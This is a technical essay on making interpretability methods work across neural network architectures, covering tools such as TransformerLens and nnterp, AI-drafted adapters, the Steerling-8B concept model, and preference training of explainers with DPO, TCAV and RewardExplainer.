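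$$c(g\cdot z)=\rho(c(z)),\qquad \rho(s)>s$$

The function ρ can raise the score by any amount, because people can measure size in different units and still agree on what it means. Under the second requirement, if the prediction "apple" depends only on the apple being small and round, changing the picture's background should not change the prediction.

Each symmetry leads to a constraint that measures how far a model violates that symmetry. Developers can add these constraints to the training loss of any architecture, but this only encourages the model to satisfy them and does not guarantee that it will. To guarantee it, even on inputs unlike the training data, developers must build the constraints into a new architecture.

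To test the theory, Barbiero and colleagues examined whether existing vision-language models give concepts the expected meaning and whether existing language models' predictions depend only on the concepts. They also built language models that follow the theory, and report that these perform as well as equivalent opaque models. They conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from poor design. This claim is more relevant to whether interpretability reduces accuracy than to whether one method fits every network.

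The theory does not specify which concepts to use. Barbiero and colleagues say that different users need different premises, and they regard this as a strength because the same procedure can produce a theory for each user. But the method then requires work specific to the network's subject matter instead of its components. A researcher can check the meaning of "size" in an image model by enlarging an apple, but checking a concept in a protein model takes the same biological expertise as labelling a feature.

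## What does building for one architecture cost, and is generality worth paying for?

Even the most general methods require some work specific to each network. Few published figures show how much, and it is easy to confuse the work needed for a new architecture with the work needed for a new model. Researchers have to write software to read a new architecture's activations only once, but they usually have to train new sparse autoencoders for every new model, even if the architecture hasn't changed. A more general method can reduce the work of supporting new architectures, but researchers still have to do the work specific to each model.

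### Software that works on many models

To patch or steer a model, researchers need code that reads and changes its activations while it runs. Most open-weight models run on Hugging Face's Transformers library, where each architecture has its own naming scheme. For example, GPT-2's layers are called `model.transformer.h` and Llama's `model.model.layers`. The two models have much the same layout, but code written for one model's names fails on the other.

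In *nnterp*, Dumas (2025) compares two ways of handling the different names that architectures use for the same parts. TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, rebuilt every architecture inside a single transformer implementation. This gave the parts the same names in every model, but a rebuilt model could differ slightly from the original. NNsight runs the original Hugging Face code, which preserves the model's exact behaviour but leaves the researcher to deal with the different names. Dumas's library, nnterp, is a thin layer on top of NNsight that standardises the names. In late 2025 it covered more than 50 models.

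TransformerLens has since given up its original approach. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that adding models was the biggest problem with the earlier versions. Each new architecture took a lot of programming, any difference from the Hugging Face version could cause bugs, and requests for missing models kept piling up. In a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors pay for projects, the maintainers also mentioned the work of checking each new implementation.

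Version 3.0, released in April 2026 after more than a year of work, keeps the Hugging Face code and adds an adapter for each architecture. Each adapter maps its architecture's parts onto common ones, such as attention, feed-forward and normalisation layers. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, and 3.0 launched with 48 architectures.

| Library | Code it runs | Work for a new architecture | Main weakness |
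|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 1 and 2 | Its own version of the model | A new implementation | The version may differ from the original |
| TransformerLens 3 | Hugging Face | An adapter | The adapter may handle a part wrongly |
| NNsight | Hugging Face | None, if Hugging Face has the model | Names and formats vary between models |
| nnterp | Hugging Face, through NNsight | A list of names, if automatic renaming fails | Expects attention and a feed-forward block in every layer |

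An adapter takes less work than a new implementation, but its author still has to understand the architecture. According to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide*, contributors should be able to follow a model's code from input to output, and they must identify its type of attention, position encoding, normalisation and feed-forward block.

Libraries that run Hugging Face's code can break when Hugging Face changes it. In version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return an array of activations instead of a tuple (a short list) containing that array. Code that took the first item of the tuple would now get the activations for only the first text in the batch, possibly without an error. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments. nnterp's tests caught the problem on the first day because they run every time a model is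 loaded. They check, for example, that activations have the expected shape and that interventions change the output.

Old analysis code can give different results even with a correct adapter. Earlier versions of TransformerLens simplified a model's weights by default when loading it. For instance, if a normalisation layer multiplies a number by 2 and the next matrix multiplies it by 3, the library can replace these factors with 1 and 6 without changing the product. TransformerLens no longer does this by default, which its migration guide calls the biggest change in behaviour. Researchers whose analysis relies on simplified weights, such as those who measure how much each component adds to a logit, now have to switch the simplification on.

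### AI-written adapters

In April 2026, Larson was building a tool that would let Claude, Anthropic's AI model, draft an adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture. In June, TransformerLens supported more than 9,000 models in over 50 architecture families. By September, it supported more than 15,000 in over 140, according to its code repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*.

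One update in the summer, with Claude Fable 5 as co-author, added adapters for dozens of architectures. They include the recurrent models Falcon Mamba and RWKV-4, several hybrids, the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA 2, and HyenaDNA, which processes DNA sequences with long convolutions instead of attention. The update is the best evidence so far that AI has made it easier to study new architectures.

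New architectures also keep arriving. The update removed 49 entries, including some that were already supported, from the project's list of unsupported architectures. A new search of Hugging Face added 19, so the list shrank only from 514 to 484. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) counted ten main open-weight model releases from 27 January to 17 February 2026.

AI agents are well suited to writing adapters because the result is easy to check. The adapted model has to produce the same numbers as the original, and it did so exactly for many of the new architectures, including RWKV-4. The checks also exposed errors in TransformerLens's existing code. One left dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero, switched on after training for any model that used it. A researcher could therefore have run the same text twice and recorded different activations.

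The tests missed other errors. Many of the new models were too large for the developers' hardware, so they tested tiny versions with random weights. The tiny version of Trinity, a mixture-of-experts model from Arcee, scored 100 on the first three sets of tests. When the developers tried a real Trinity model with 6 billion parameters, the weight simplification described above raised its loss from 2.34 to 10.87, which means its perplexity rose from about 10 to more than 50,000. The model still worked without the simplification. During the update, the project had verified 1,109 of its 15,585 supported models, or about 7%.

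The repository does not give the hours of human review or the cost of running Claude, so the saving is unknown. Access to a model's activations can also be incomplete. The RWKV-4 adapter runs the recurrent update as a single unit, so researchers can read its input and output vectors but cannot change the memory partway through. TransformerLens gives fuller access to Mamba and can calculate hidden attention matrices for Mamba-2, although its support for these models is still labeled experimental.

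An adapter only gives a method access to a model's internals. Porting the method is harder to automate because there is usually no known correct answer to check the result against. For example, when Sharma and colleagues moved ROME to Mamba, they had to experiment to find which matrix to edit. An AI agent could run such experiments, but there seem to be no published measurements of how often agents port interpretability methods correctly or how much time they save.

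The literature also appears to have no estimates of how long it takes people to port a circuit or a method to a new architecture, even though several papers describe the changes in detail. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that it took them a few hours to understand the circuits they found for a prompt of only tens of words, but that is the time needed to explain one model's response to one prompt with a method that already works.

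### The compute cost of each new model

Google DeepMind published the best-known compute figures. Its Gemma Scope collection (2024) contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, and the company stored about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 petabytes) of activations. For Gemma Scope 2 (2025), which covers the Gemma 3 models, it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

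Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are both transformers, but Google DeepMind still needed a second collection because tools trained on one model do not fit the coordinates of another. A recipe that worked on every architecture would not have avoided this retraining. Translating the old autoencoders might have reduced it, as it did for Chen and colleagues on a small model.

Conversely, a new architecture does not always require a new method. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, yet its developer, Alibaba, has released Qwen Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for it. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-9B Base* (2026), a page on a site for exploring interpretability tools, includes autoencoders from this collection with about 64,000 features each. These autoencoders read the residual stream, which ordinary transformers also have.

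The same page has a tool that searches for attention heads, for example by how strongly they behave like induction heads. The eight heads it displays are in layers 3, 15, 19, 23, 27 and 31. These are all attention layers, which make up only a quarter of the model's layers. The tool still works on a hybrid model, but it doesn't search the recurrent layers, and Zeng and colleagues found that a group of those layers determines what the model looks up. A researcher who finds heads this way could easily assume that the search covered the whole model.

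### Training an interpretable model

Developers can put resources into making a model interpretable during training instead of explaining each finished model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, the diffusion model that Nguyen used to test integrated gradients. They argue that methods applied after training look for structures that nothing in training encouraged the model to form. They cite a study in which random baselines did as well as fully trained sparse autoencoders on tests of probing and causal editing. If that result holds widely, some of the compute spent on large autoencoder collections has been less useful than it seems.

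Guide Labs changed the usual training process at five points:

- **Data:** the training text has labels for the concepts in each passage.
- **Architecture:** a concept module sits between the transformer and the matrix that produces the logits.
- **Objective:** training hides some of the tokens, so the model learns to handle missing ones.
- **Loss:** extra terms encourage the model to match the labels and to use the concepts for most of its predictions.
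- **Evaluation:** the developers measure interpretability as well as performance.

The concept module makes the logit of each possible next word *y* a sum:

$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept *c*, and ρ(y) is the remainder that the concepts do not explain. A logit of 5 might consist of 3 from "astronomy", 1.5 from "formal tone" and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing "astronomy" would lower the logit by exactly 3. With an ordinary model, researchers have to estimate such effects and then check them.

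Training with masked tokens addresses Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that removal tests use unfamiliar inputs. Steerling-8B saw masked tokens throughout its training, so masking a word is a fairer test of how much the word matters. Diffusion training already includes this masking, but ordinary next-token training does not.

Labelling the data was a large project. Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with its topics, purpose and style. The tags for a fishing scene in the Pokémon series, for example, included "fishing-techniques" and "lighthearted". The model produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct, and the company grouped these into more than 33,000 concepts. It then trained another model to apply the concepts to 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

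Guide Labs put reliability ahead of ability and chose the smallest model that followed the tag format consistently, because a 1% error rate in the format would have spoiled about 440,000 passages. It used a lenient standard for accuracy, counting a label as correct if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance. In a separate study, the company tested whether people could understand the concepts.

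Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. A model with less training would probably score lower even if it weren't built to be interpretable, so the loss due to interpretability could be well below 10%. The benchmarks don't measure that loss because they don't show how Steerling-8B would compare with an ordinary model trained with the same compute.

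Smaller models provide a better test. Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They found a small penalty that stayed constant with scale, while interpretability scores improved. The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and they expect it to make up less than 1% in the largest models. These results suggest that the concept module itself adds little overhead, but they don't include the cost of the labels.

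This approach is in some ways more general than a sparse autoencoder. The labels are attached to the text, so developers can reuse them for another architecture. The module needs only a hidden state and an output matrix, and it worked on autoregressive and diffusion models. But developers get the full benefit only if they train a model this way from the start. Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from adding the constraints to a finished model, so the approach is much less useful for explaining an existing model such as Qwen3.5.

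It also explains only the last stage of the computation. A researcher can see that "astronomy" raised the score of a word, but not how the transformer detected that the text was about astronomy. The labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The model's arithmetic would still give the correct effect of removing the concept, but the name would mislead anyone who used it to check for bias.

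### Should general methods be a priority?

Some interpretability researchers think that dependence on one architecture is not a serious problem. They think the main hurdle is understanding a single model that can produce fluent language, because nobody knows how to write such a program by hand or how even GPT-2 does it. They compare this to understanding an alien mind, and expect the second alien to be much easier to understand than the first. On this view, working on generality now would slow down the work that matters most.

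Several results suggest that work on one architecture can help with others. Wang and colleagues could look for induction in Mamba because others had already worked out how transformers do it, and the algorithm turned out to be much the same. ROME's main ideas, causal tracing and rank-one editing, also carried over, although the method had seemed specific to transformers.

However, later models can also be difficult in new ways. An ordinary transformer has no router, so studying one does not prepare researchers for a patch that changes which experts run. Even a familiar architecture can be difficult, as WriteSAE's replacement test failed on a larger model from the same family. The comparison with aliens is more convincing for findings, which give researchers something specific to look for, than for trained tools, which researchers have to fit and test again.

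Another argument for concentrating on one architecture is that safety may require only one interpretable model at each level of capability. If developers can make a good case for using that model, it doesn't matter that others remain opaque. But the argument holds only if developers will choose a model for its interpretability. Steerling-8B shows that a company can build such a model at a modest size, but not that anyone would give up a more capable model to use it.

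Developers have chosen architectures for reasons other than interpretability, and interpretability researchers have had to follow. This supports the main argument for general methods, which is that large language models in their present form may not lead to the most advanced AI. We could then learn too little about the systems that matter from methods that depend too heavily on language models. Architectures are already changing, as with the hybrid Qwen3.5, which Alibaba released in February 2026. Researchers therefore have reason to test their methods on other architectures even if they expect language models to remain dominant.

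Advocates of general methods also see generality as a sign that a method is sound. If different architectures learn similar algorithms from the same data, a method that does not depend on the architecture is less likely to mistake a quirk of one implementation for the algorithm. Problems with architecture-specific units give this argument some support. Sharkey and colleagues point out that individual attention heads, like neurons, often have several unrelated roles, and that attention patterns can be misleading. A method that treats each head as a unit may therefore be flawed even on the transformers it was designed for.

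But a method's generality is weak evidence that it captures something fundamental, as some advocates of generality accept. The method may instead assume too little to be wrong. Sutter and colleagues found that causal abstraction with unrestricted maps can fit even models that have learned nothing. Architecture-specific methods can also be worth the effort of building. TreeSHAP is fast, for example, and MambaLRP scores well on faithfulness.

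The two surveys of the field, by Sharkey and colleagues in 2025 and Barez and colleagues in 2026, both list work beyond the usual models as an open problem. Researchers can test a method on more models without redesigning it first. Paulo and colleagues, for example, mostly ran existing tools on recurrent models. Such tests are getting easier as libraries add architectures, and it makes sense to run them as soon as a method works on one model. It is harder to justify delaying a useful method until someone finds a version that works on everything.

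Generality is most worth the effort in shared software, because everyone who studies an architecture can use the same adapter, and its developers can check it against the original model. For methods, it may be most valuable to develop tests that work across architectures, such as removal and replacement tests. AI agents can already write much of the code for a port, but they and their human colleagues need a way to tell whether the result is right.

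## Can preference training take the place of purpose-built design?

Moving a method to a new architecture takes expert work, partly because someone has to decide again what to look for and where. Preference training might avoid some of this work, because people can often tell which of two explanations is better even if they can't say what makes it better. If a training procedure needs only such comparisons, researchers could use it with any architecture that can produce candidate explanations.

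Written criteria for a good explanation can mislead. Researchers who want an understandable model usually minimise something they can count, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree. But Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones. They also simulated designers minimising one quantity when users care about another, and found that the best model for the users could rank very low by the designers' measure. This is a reason to ask people, since measuring the right quantity on a few examples could work better than measuring the wrong one precisely.

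Some evidence also supports the hope that one procedure could serve many architectures. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents using human comparisons of their behaviour. Dario Amodei, a co-author, has said that this work kept standard architectures nearly unchanged. Preference training later became a standard step in making chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, however, an explainer has to be right about another model as well as produce answers that people like.

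### From comparisons to a trained explainer

Suppose a judge compares two explanations of the same output, A and B. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each explanation a score *r* and assumes that

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If explanation A scores 2 and explanation B scores 1, the judge prefers A about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. The scores therefore rank explanations, but they don't show whether any of them is good.

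Nobody knows the scores in advance, so researchers often train a reward model, a network that predicts them. For each pair, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}=-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-)$$

where r⁺ is the score of the explanation that the judge preferred. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the judge preferred A and 1.31 if the judge preferred B. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original version, the reference model.

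Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal generator π* for a given reward satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* is a candidate explanation, and c(x) depends only on the input. Both explanations in a pair have the same input, so c(x) cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that gradient descent can minimise directly:

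$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

For example, let β be 0.5. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred explanation and halves the other's, the loss falls to 0.41.

This formula does not refer to attention, convolutions or recurrence. But it requires a generator that can calculate each candidate's probability and be trained by gradient descent, which rules out some explainers.

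DPO controls only the relative change in the two probabilities, as D'Oosterlinck (2025) points out in *Interpreting and Aligning Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis from Ghent University. In the example, the loss is also 0.41 if the preferred explanation becomes half as likely and the other becomes an eighth as likely, so the generator may learn to produce both less often. D'Oosterlinck's alternative, anchored preference optimisation, lets developers specify whether each probability should rise or fall.

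The choice of preference-training variant may affect how easy a model is to interpret. *Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied models deliberately trained to have particular behaviours, and found that one variant of DPO produced models that were harder to interpret. This suggests that preference training a model can make it harder for an explainer to interpret. The study trained behaviours, not explanations, so it is not evidence against preference-trained explainers.

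D'Oosterlinck's thesis also examines which comparisons are worth collecting. A useful pair differs in a few relevant respects and little else. Learning that someone prefers a thin pizza crust reveals more about their tastes than learning that they prefer pizza to cobblestones. D'Oosterlinck tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several sets of preference pairs made from the same prompts. The best results came from pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo had minimally revised one of the model's own answers, and comparisons between very different answers could even make the model worse. The experiment was on improving a chatbot, not on training explanations, but explanations seem likely to have the same problem. If two explanations differ in length, tone and the cause they name, a judge's choice doesn't show which difference mattered.

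### Judging models by how easily people use them

Lage and colleagues used human feedback to choose among models that were already trained. They trained 500 decision trees on each dataset, all above a set accuracy, then searched for the one that people could use most easily. Participants were shown a tree and some data and asked what the tree would predict. The faster they answered, the higher the tree scored, so they never stated a preference.

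Testing 500 trees on people would take too long, so a statistical model estimated response times for untested trees from the results for similar trees that had been tested. The next tree to test was the one with the lowest result when its uncertainty was subtracted from its estimate. For example, a tree with an estimate of 20 seconds and an uncertainty of 6 seconds (a result of 14) would be tested before one with an estimate of 17 seconds and an uncertainty of 1 second (a result of 16).

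The participants were machine learning researchers, nine for a dataset about poisonous mushrooms and seven for one about income. Over ten rounds, response times fell by more than practice seemed to explain. The search moved towards trees with few nodes and short paths on the mushroom data, and towards trees that used few features on the income data. This is what we would expect if the argument for preference training were right, because no one had told the algorithm to look for these properties. But the differences were not statistically significant. In an earlier pilot with online workers, average times for two trees were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of 2 to 3 seconds. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full run with that many workers would cost around $1,000.

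They also applied the method to neural networks, which people cannot follow step by step. For each input, they fitted a small decision tree that imitated the network's behavior near that input. They tested this version only with automatic scores instead of people.

*Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, by Milani, Zhang and colleagues, introduces PASTEL, a method that generates new models as it learns the user's preferences. The models are decision trees that control an agent in a simple environment. One agent balances a pole on a cart, and another changes lanes to avoid potholes. PASTEL describes each tree with four numbers, including its depth, its number of leaves and the reward the agent earns. It treats the user's score for a tree as a weighted sum of these numbers and estimates the weights from the user's choices between pairs of trees.

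DPO cannot train a decision tree, because small changes to a tree don't produce smooth changes in its decisions. PASTEL instead uses an evolutionary algorithm, which swaps branches between trees, makes random changes, and favours trees that score well under the current weights. After 20 comparisons on the pole task and 40 on the pothole task, the chosen trees scored 0.987 and 0.977 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best tree the algorithm could find if it knew the user's weights. Without new trees, the scores were 0.887 and 0.935. On the pothole task, asking all the questions before generating new trees lowered the score to 0.716.

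The users were simulated, and their choices followed the same weighted sum that PASTEL was trying to learn. This makes the task easier than learning from people, who may care about something outside the four numbers. Milani and colleagues assume that the numbers capture everything relevant. Someone therefore still had to specify what could make a tree better, and the comparisons determined only how much each property mattered. The paper's test of noisy answers is also unconvincing, because it treats larger values of a parameter as harder, but in the paper's formula they make the simulated user more consistent.

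In both studies, the decision tree is the model itself, so people who read it correctly can't be misled about how it works. An explanation that is separate from the neural network it describes doesn't have this advantage.

### Explanations that help a listener

People also need different explanations depending on what they know. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a "speaker" to explain an image classifier to a "listener". The speaker takes the classifier's internal representation of an image and selects a few claims from a fixed list, such as "yellow belly: yes". The listener then predicts the classifier's answer from these claims alone.

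The training signal rewards claims that are true of the image and that help the listener:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{true positives}+\gamma\,\text{true negatives}}{\text{number of claims}}+\alpha\,P(\text{listener guesses the classifier's answer})$$

Teneggi and colleagues set γ to 0.4, because it is easy to list features that a bird doesn't have, and α to 0.2. Suppose an explanation contains four correct claims that a feature is present, one correct claim that a feature is absent, and one wrong claim. The first term is 4.4/6, or 0.73. If the listener gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the total is 0.91.

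For each image, the speaker produces four candidate explanations, and ranking them by score gives six preference pairs. DPO then updates the speaker on these pairs, the listener retrains on the new explanations, and the cycle repeats. The table shows how often the simulated listeners recovered the classifier's answer. The literal speaker learned only to make true claims. V-IP is an existing method that selects informative claims one at a time.

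| Images | Literal speaker | Speaker trained to help the listener | V-IP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 13.5% | 52.8% | 26.2% |
| 300 ImageNet classes | 33.7% | 67.1% | 51.1% |
| Chest X-rays, two classes | 84.6% | 98.7% | Not tested |

V-IP did better when the explanations were long enough. The speaker could also adapt to simulated listeners with different tastes, for example by using clinical terms for a "doctor" and everyday ones for a "patient". This didn't reduce the listeners' accuracy.

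Teneggi and colleagues then ran the bird task with 40 people, who had to choose among five species from the claims alone. The new speakers improved accuracy overall, but results for particular species show how much a simulated listener can differ from a person. For the American goldfinch, the simulated listener was always right, while people were right 52% of the time. A speaker that avoided claims about bills, tails and body shape, which the researchers thought people might find difficult, raised human accuracy to 79%. For Wilson's warbler, the same restriction lowered human accuracy from 60% to 36%, because the bill was a useful clue.

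A listener's success also reveals little about why the classifier gave its answer. The first term in the score measures whether a claim is true of the image, not whether the classifier used it. A classifier might recognise a bird by the branch behind it while the speaker describes the bird's yellow belly. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that their aim differs from finding the concepts a classifier relies on. They also found that the trained speaker described birds of the same species more uniformly than the human annotations did. A fixed description for each species would communicate the label efficiently but would hardly explain the decision on a particular photograph.

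### Why people can prefer the wrong explanation

The main objection to preference training is that it rewards explanations for being plausible rather than faithful to the network. People can judge whether an explanation is clear and sensible, but they usually cannot tell whether the network works that way. Training on their choices could therefore make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

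The most relevant evidence comes from an image generator that Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, trained to produce pictures of the concepts a classifier uses. To compare pictures, they relied on an older method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A researcher collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The direction that separates them, *v*, represents the concept. TCAV then counts how often a small step in that direction would increase the network's score for a class:

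$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\left[\nabla_h f(x)\cdot v>0\right]$$

X is a set of images of the class, *f* is the class score and *h* is the activation. If the step increases the "zebra" score for 45 of 50 zebra photographs, stripes have a TCAV score of 0.9.

People normally have to guess which concepts to test. Taparia and colleagues instead used a question-answering model to extract 20 keywords from photographs of the class. A reinforcement learning agent picks a keyword, Stable Diffusion generates ten pictures, and the method randomly splits them into two groups. The group with the higher TCAV score becomes the preferred one, and Stable Diffusion then trains on the pair unless either group already scores above 0.7. For zebras, this produced pictures of stripes, trees and mud.

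Taparia and colleagues also had eight computer science students choose between groups of pictures during training, and in another version had GPT-4o score them. They concluded that the students and GPT-4o could match pictures to the class but couldn't find what a specific network responds to, because they saw only the images and not the activations. Using people also took about three times as long.

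In a separate survey, participants saw pictures generated by the new method alongside patches that an earlier method had cut from photographs of the class. Both kinds had similar TCAV scores. Laypeople failed to recognise the generated concepts as important 92% of the time and experts 65%, compared with 7% and 10% for the patches. If TCAV is right about which concepts matter, training on these people's choices would have taught the generator to avoid concepts that the network uses.

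However, TCAV could be wrong. When Taparia and colleagues used the default linear classifier, the TCAV score for dots on the last layer of one image network averaged 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.54. When they used logistic regression, the score was zero every time. The survey therefore shows that people and TCAV disagree, but not which is right. In a check on zebra photographs, removing the regions that matched each concept gave the same order of importance as TCAV, which gives the scores some support.

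People can also find an explanation helpful without knowing whether it is true. Of 19 machine learning engineers who saw the generated concepts, 18 agreed that the explanation helped them understand the network. Such impressions call for caution, because when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran causal tests on OpenAI's GPT-4-generated descriptions of GPT-2 components, almost none passed.

### Preference pairs from causal tests

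Supporters of preference training can reply that an experiment on the explained model, instead of a person, can determine which explanation is better. The TCAV score is a step in this direction, but it uses gradients to estimate the effect of a small change. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the change and measures the result.

The explainer is a language model that explains reward models. Given a prompt and two responses, it generates a possible explanation of what the higher-reward response does better, such as breaking a procedure into ordered steps. To test that explanation, another language model adds ordered steps to the lower-reward response and removes them from the higher-reward one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it.

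The explainer first learns to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. It then generates several explanations for each pair of responses, and DPO trains it to prefer those that pass both tests over those that don't. The table shows what share of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 explainer's explanations passed both tests on new responses.

| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer before DPO | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
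| Based on Llama 3 | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Based on Qwen3 | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| Based on Mistral | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

DPO also improved two other explainers on all three reward models, with gains of 5 to 16 percentage points across the nine pairs of explainer and reward model. The edits used in the final test came from a different language model than those used in training, so the explainer cannot have succeeded just by learning patterns specific to one model's edits.

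The results also show that an explanation can predict which response a model prefers without identifying why that response received the higher reward, so explanations need a causal test. After DPO, explanations of the Llama-based model predicted its preferred response 92% of the time, but only 48% also passed the causal test. For an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes, the figures were 74% and 21%.

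The edits are imperfect experiments because adding ordered steps may also make a response longer or more polished, and the reward model may be responding to that. The preference pairs are also rather loose by D'Oosterlinck's standard. Each pair sets a list of successful explanations against an equally long list of others, and the two lists may differ in much more than faithfulness.

Still, the explanations helped He and colleagues identify, from 50 pairs of responses, six possible biases in the Mistral-based reward model, including padding, polished language and precise statements of uncertainty. They added such features to worse responses and trained the reward models to keep rejecting those responses. On a test of resistance to such biases, the Llama-based model's score rose from 70.2 to 77.8. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8. The Qwen-based model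 gained only about one point.

These biases are another reason to be cautious about human judges. Reward models learn from preferences, so a reward model for explanations might also favour padding and confident wording. This would be especially bad in explanations, because readers rely on them to decide how far to trust another system.

### What stayed specific to each problem

Preference training reduced some of the design work in all five studies, but researchers still had to supply a good deal for each problem.

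| Study | What training selected or changed | Judge | What researchers had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | Choice among finished models | People's response times | Accurate candidate models, a measure of similarity between them, and a quiz |
| Milani and colleagues | Decision trees that control an agent | Simulated users | Four properties of a tree, and ways to alter trees |
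| Teneggi and colleagues | Selection of claims about an image | Score based on image labels and a simulated listener | A list of claims, labels for the images, and a listener |
| Taparia and colleagues | Image generator | TCAV score | Questions for extracting keywords, a layer to examine, and a threshold |
| He and colleagues | Language model that writes explanations | Reward changes after edits | Pairs of responses, example explanations, and instructions for editing |

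The training procedures differed as well. Lage and colleagues used a statistical search over finished models, and PASTEL used evolution. DPO needed a modified loss for Stable Diffusion, because a diffusion model doesn't readily provide the probability of a finished picture. That loss compares how well the new and old generators remove noise from the preferred and rejected pictures. The comparisons have the same form in each case, but researchers have to choose a training method that suits the explainer.

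A preference method can also require architecture-specific choices if its judge depends on the internals of the model being explained. TCAV reads activations, so Taparia and colleagues had to choose a layer for each network. They tested two convolutional networks and two transformers, which is the best evidence among these studies that a preference method can work across architectures. But they read GoogLeNet at a middle layer and the transformers at the final classification head, so the results provide little evidence about how the transformers reach their answers. The choice of layer can also change the score. On GoogLeNet, the concept "stripes" scored 0.67 at an earlier layer and 1.00 at a later one.

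RewardExplainer avoids this choice because it needs only the reward model's scores. It should work without changes on a reward model based on Mamba or a mixture of experts, although all three reward models in the study were ordinary transformers. Like other black-box methods, it cannot show how the network detects the features that affect the score. Its preference pairs come from testing one reward model, so a new reward model requires new tests and probably more training.

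### If a test exists, why use preferences?

The original argument for preference training was that nobody had to define a good explanation. Using a causal test to judge explanations weakens that argument, because the test supplies a definition and researchers could train on its results directly.

D'Oosterlinck's thesis, for example, treats an explanation as a prediction of how a model's output will change if some concept in the input changes. To check such predictions, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built a dataset from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote the reviews to change one aspect of the meal, such as turning "excellent lobster" into "terrible lobster" while keeping the description of a rude waiter the same. Including the edited versions, the dataset has 15,089 texts. The researchers then recorded how much each edit changed a classifier's predicted star rating.

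Six established explanation methods, including an adapted form of TCAV, predicted these changes less accurately than a simple baseline. This is another reason not to use TCAV as the only measure, although a method that fails on restaurant reviews can still work on photographs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues then trained a second AI system on some of the edited reviews to predict the classifier's response. It gave the most faithful results in their experiments on four classifier architectures. It needed no preferences, only edited examples from the same subject area.

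Preferences are more useful when the explanation is free text. RewardExplainer tests an explanation by rewriting responses and scoring them again, so gradients cannot flow back from the result to the words of the explanation. Preference pairs are a simple way to turn the result into a training signal, but they discard information, because an edit that barely changes the reward counts as much as one that changes it greatly. Reinforcement learning could use the size of the effect. It also allows other automatic judges, such as a model that reconstructs an activation from its description, which the next section discusses.

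D'Oosterlinck calls a further difficulty "somewhat of a paradox". People who want explanations for a practical purpose have to check that the explanations are correct, but they could spend the same effort testing the model's behaviour directly. RewardExplainer doesn't solve this problem, since more than half of its explanations still failed at least one of the two tests. But it does reduce the number of explanations that need testing. At the success rates for the Llama-based reward model, a researcher would have to test about three explanations before DPO to find one that passes, and about two afterwards.

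Human preferences could then play a smaller role, with people choosing only among explanations that have already passed a causal test. As a step towards this, Teneggi and colleagues suggest rewarding only claims about concepts that have a statistically significant effect on the classifier. Taparia and colleagues propose combining TCAV scores with experts' preferences. In either case, people would judge what they can see, such as whether a patient would understand the wording, and an experiment would test whether the explanation is faithful. That experiment could be nearly the same for every architecture if the question concerns only inputs and outputs, but someone still has to decide where to intervene if it concerns the network's internal computation.

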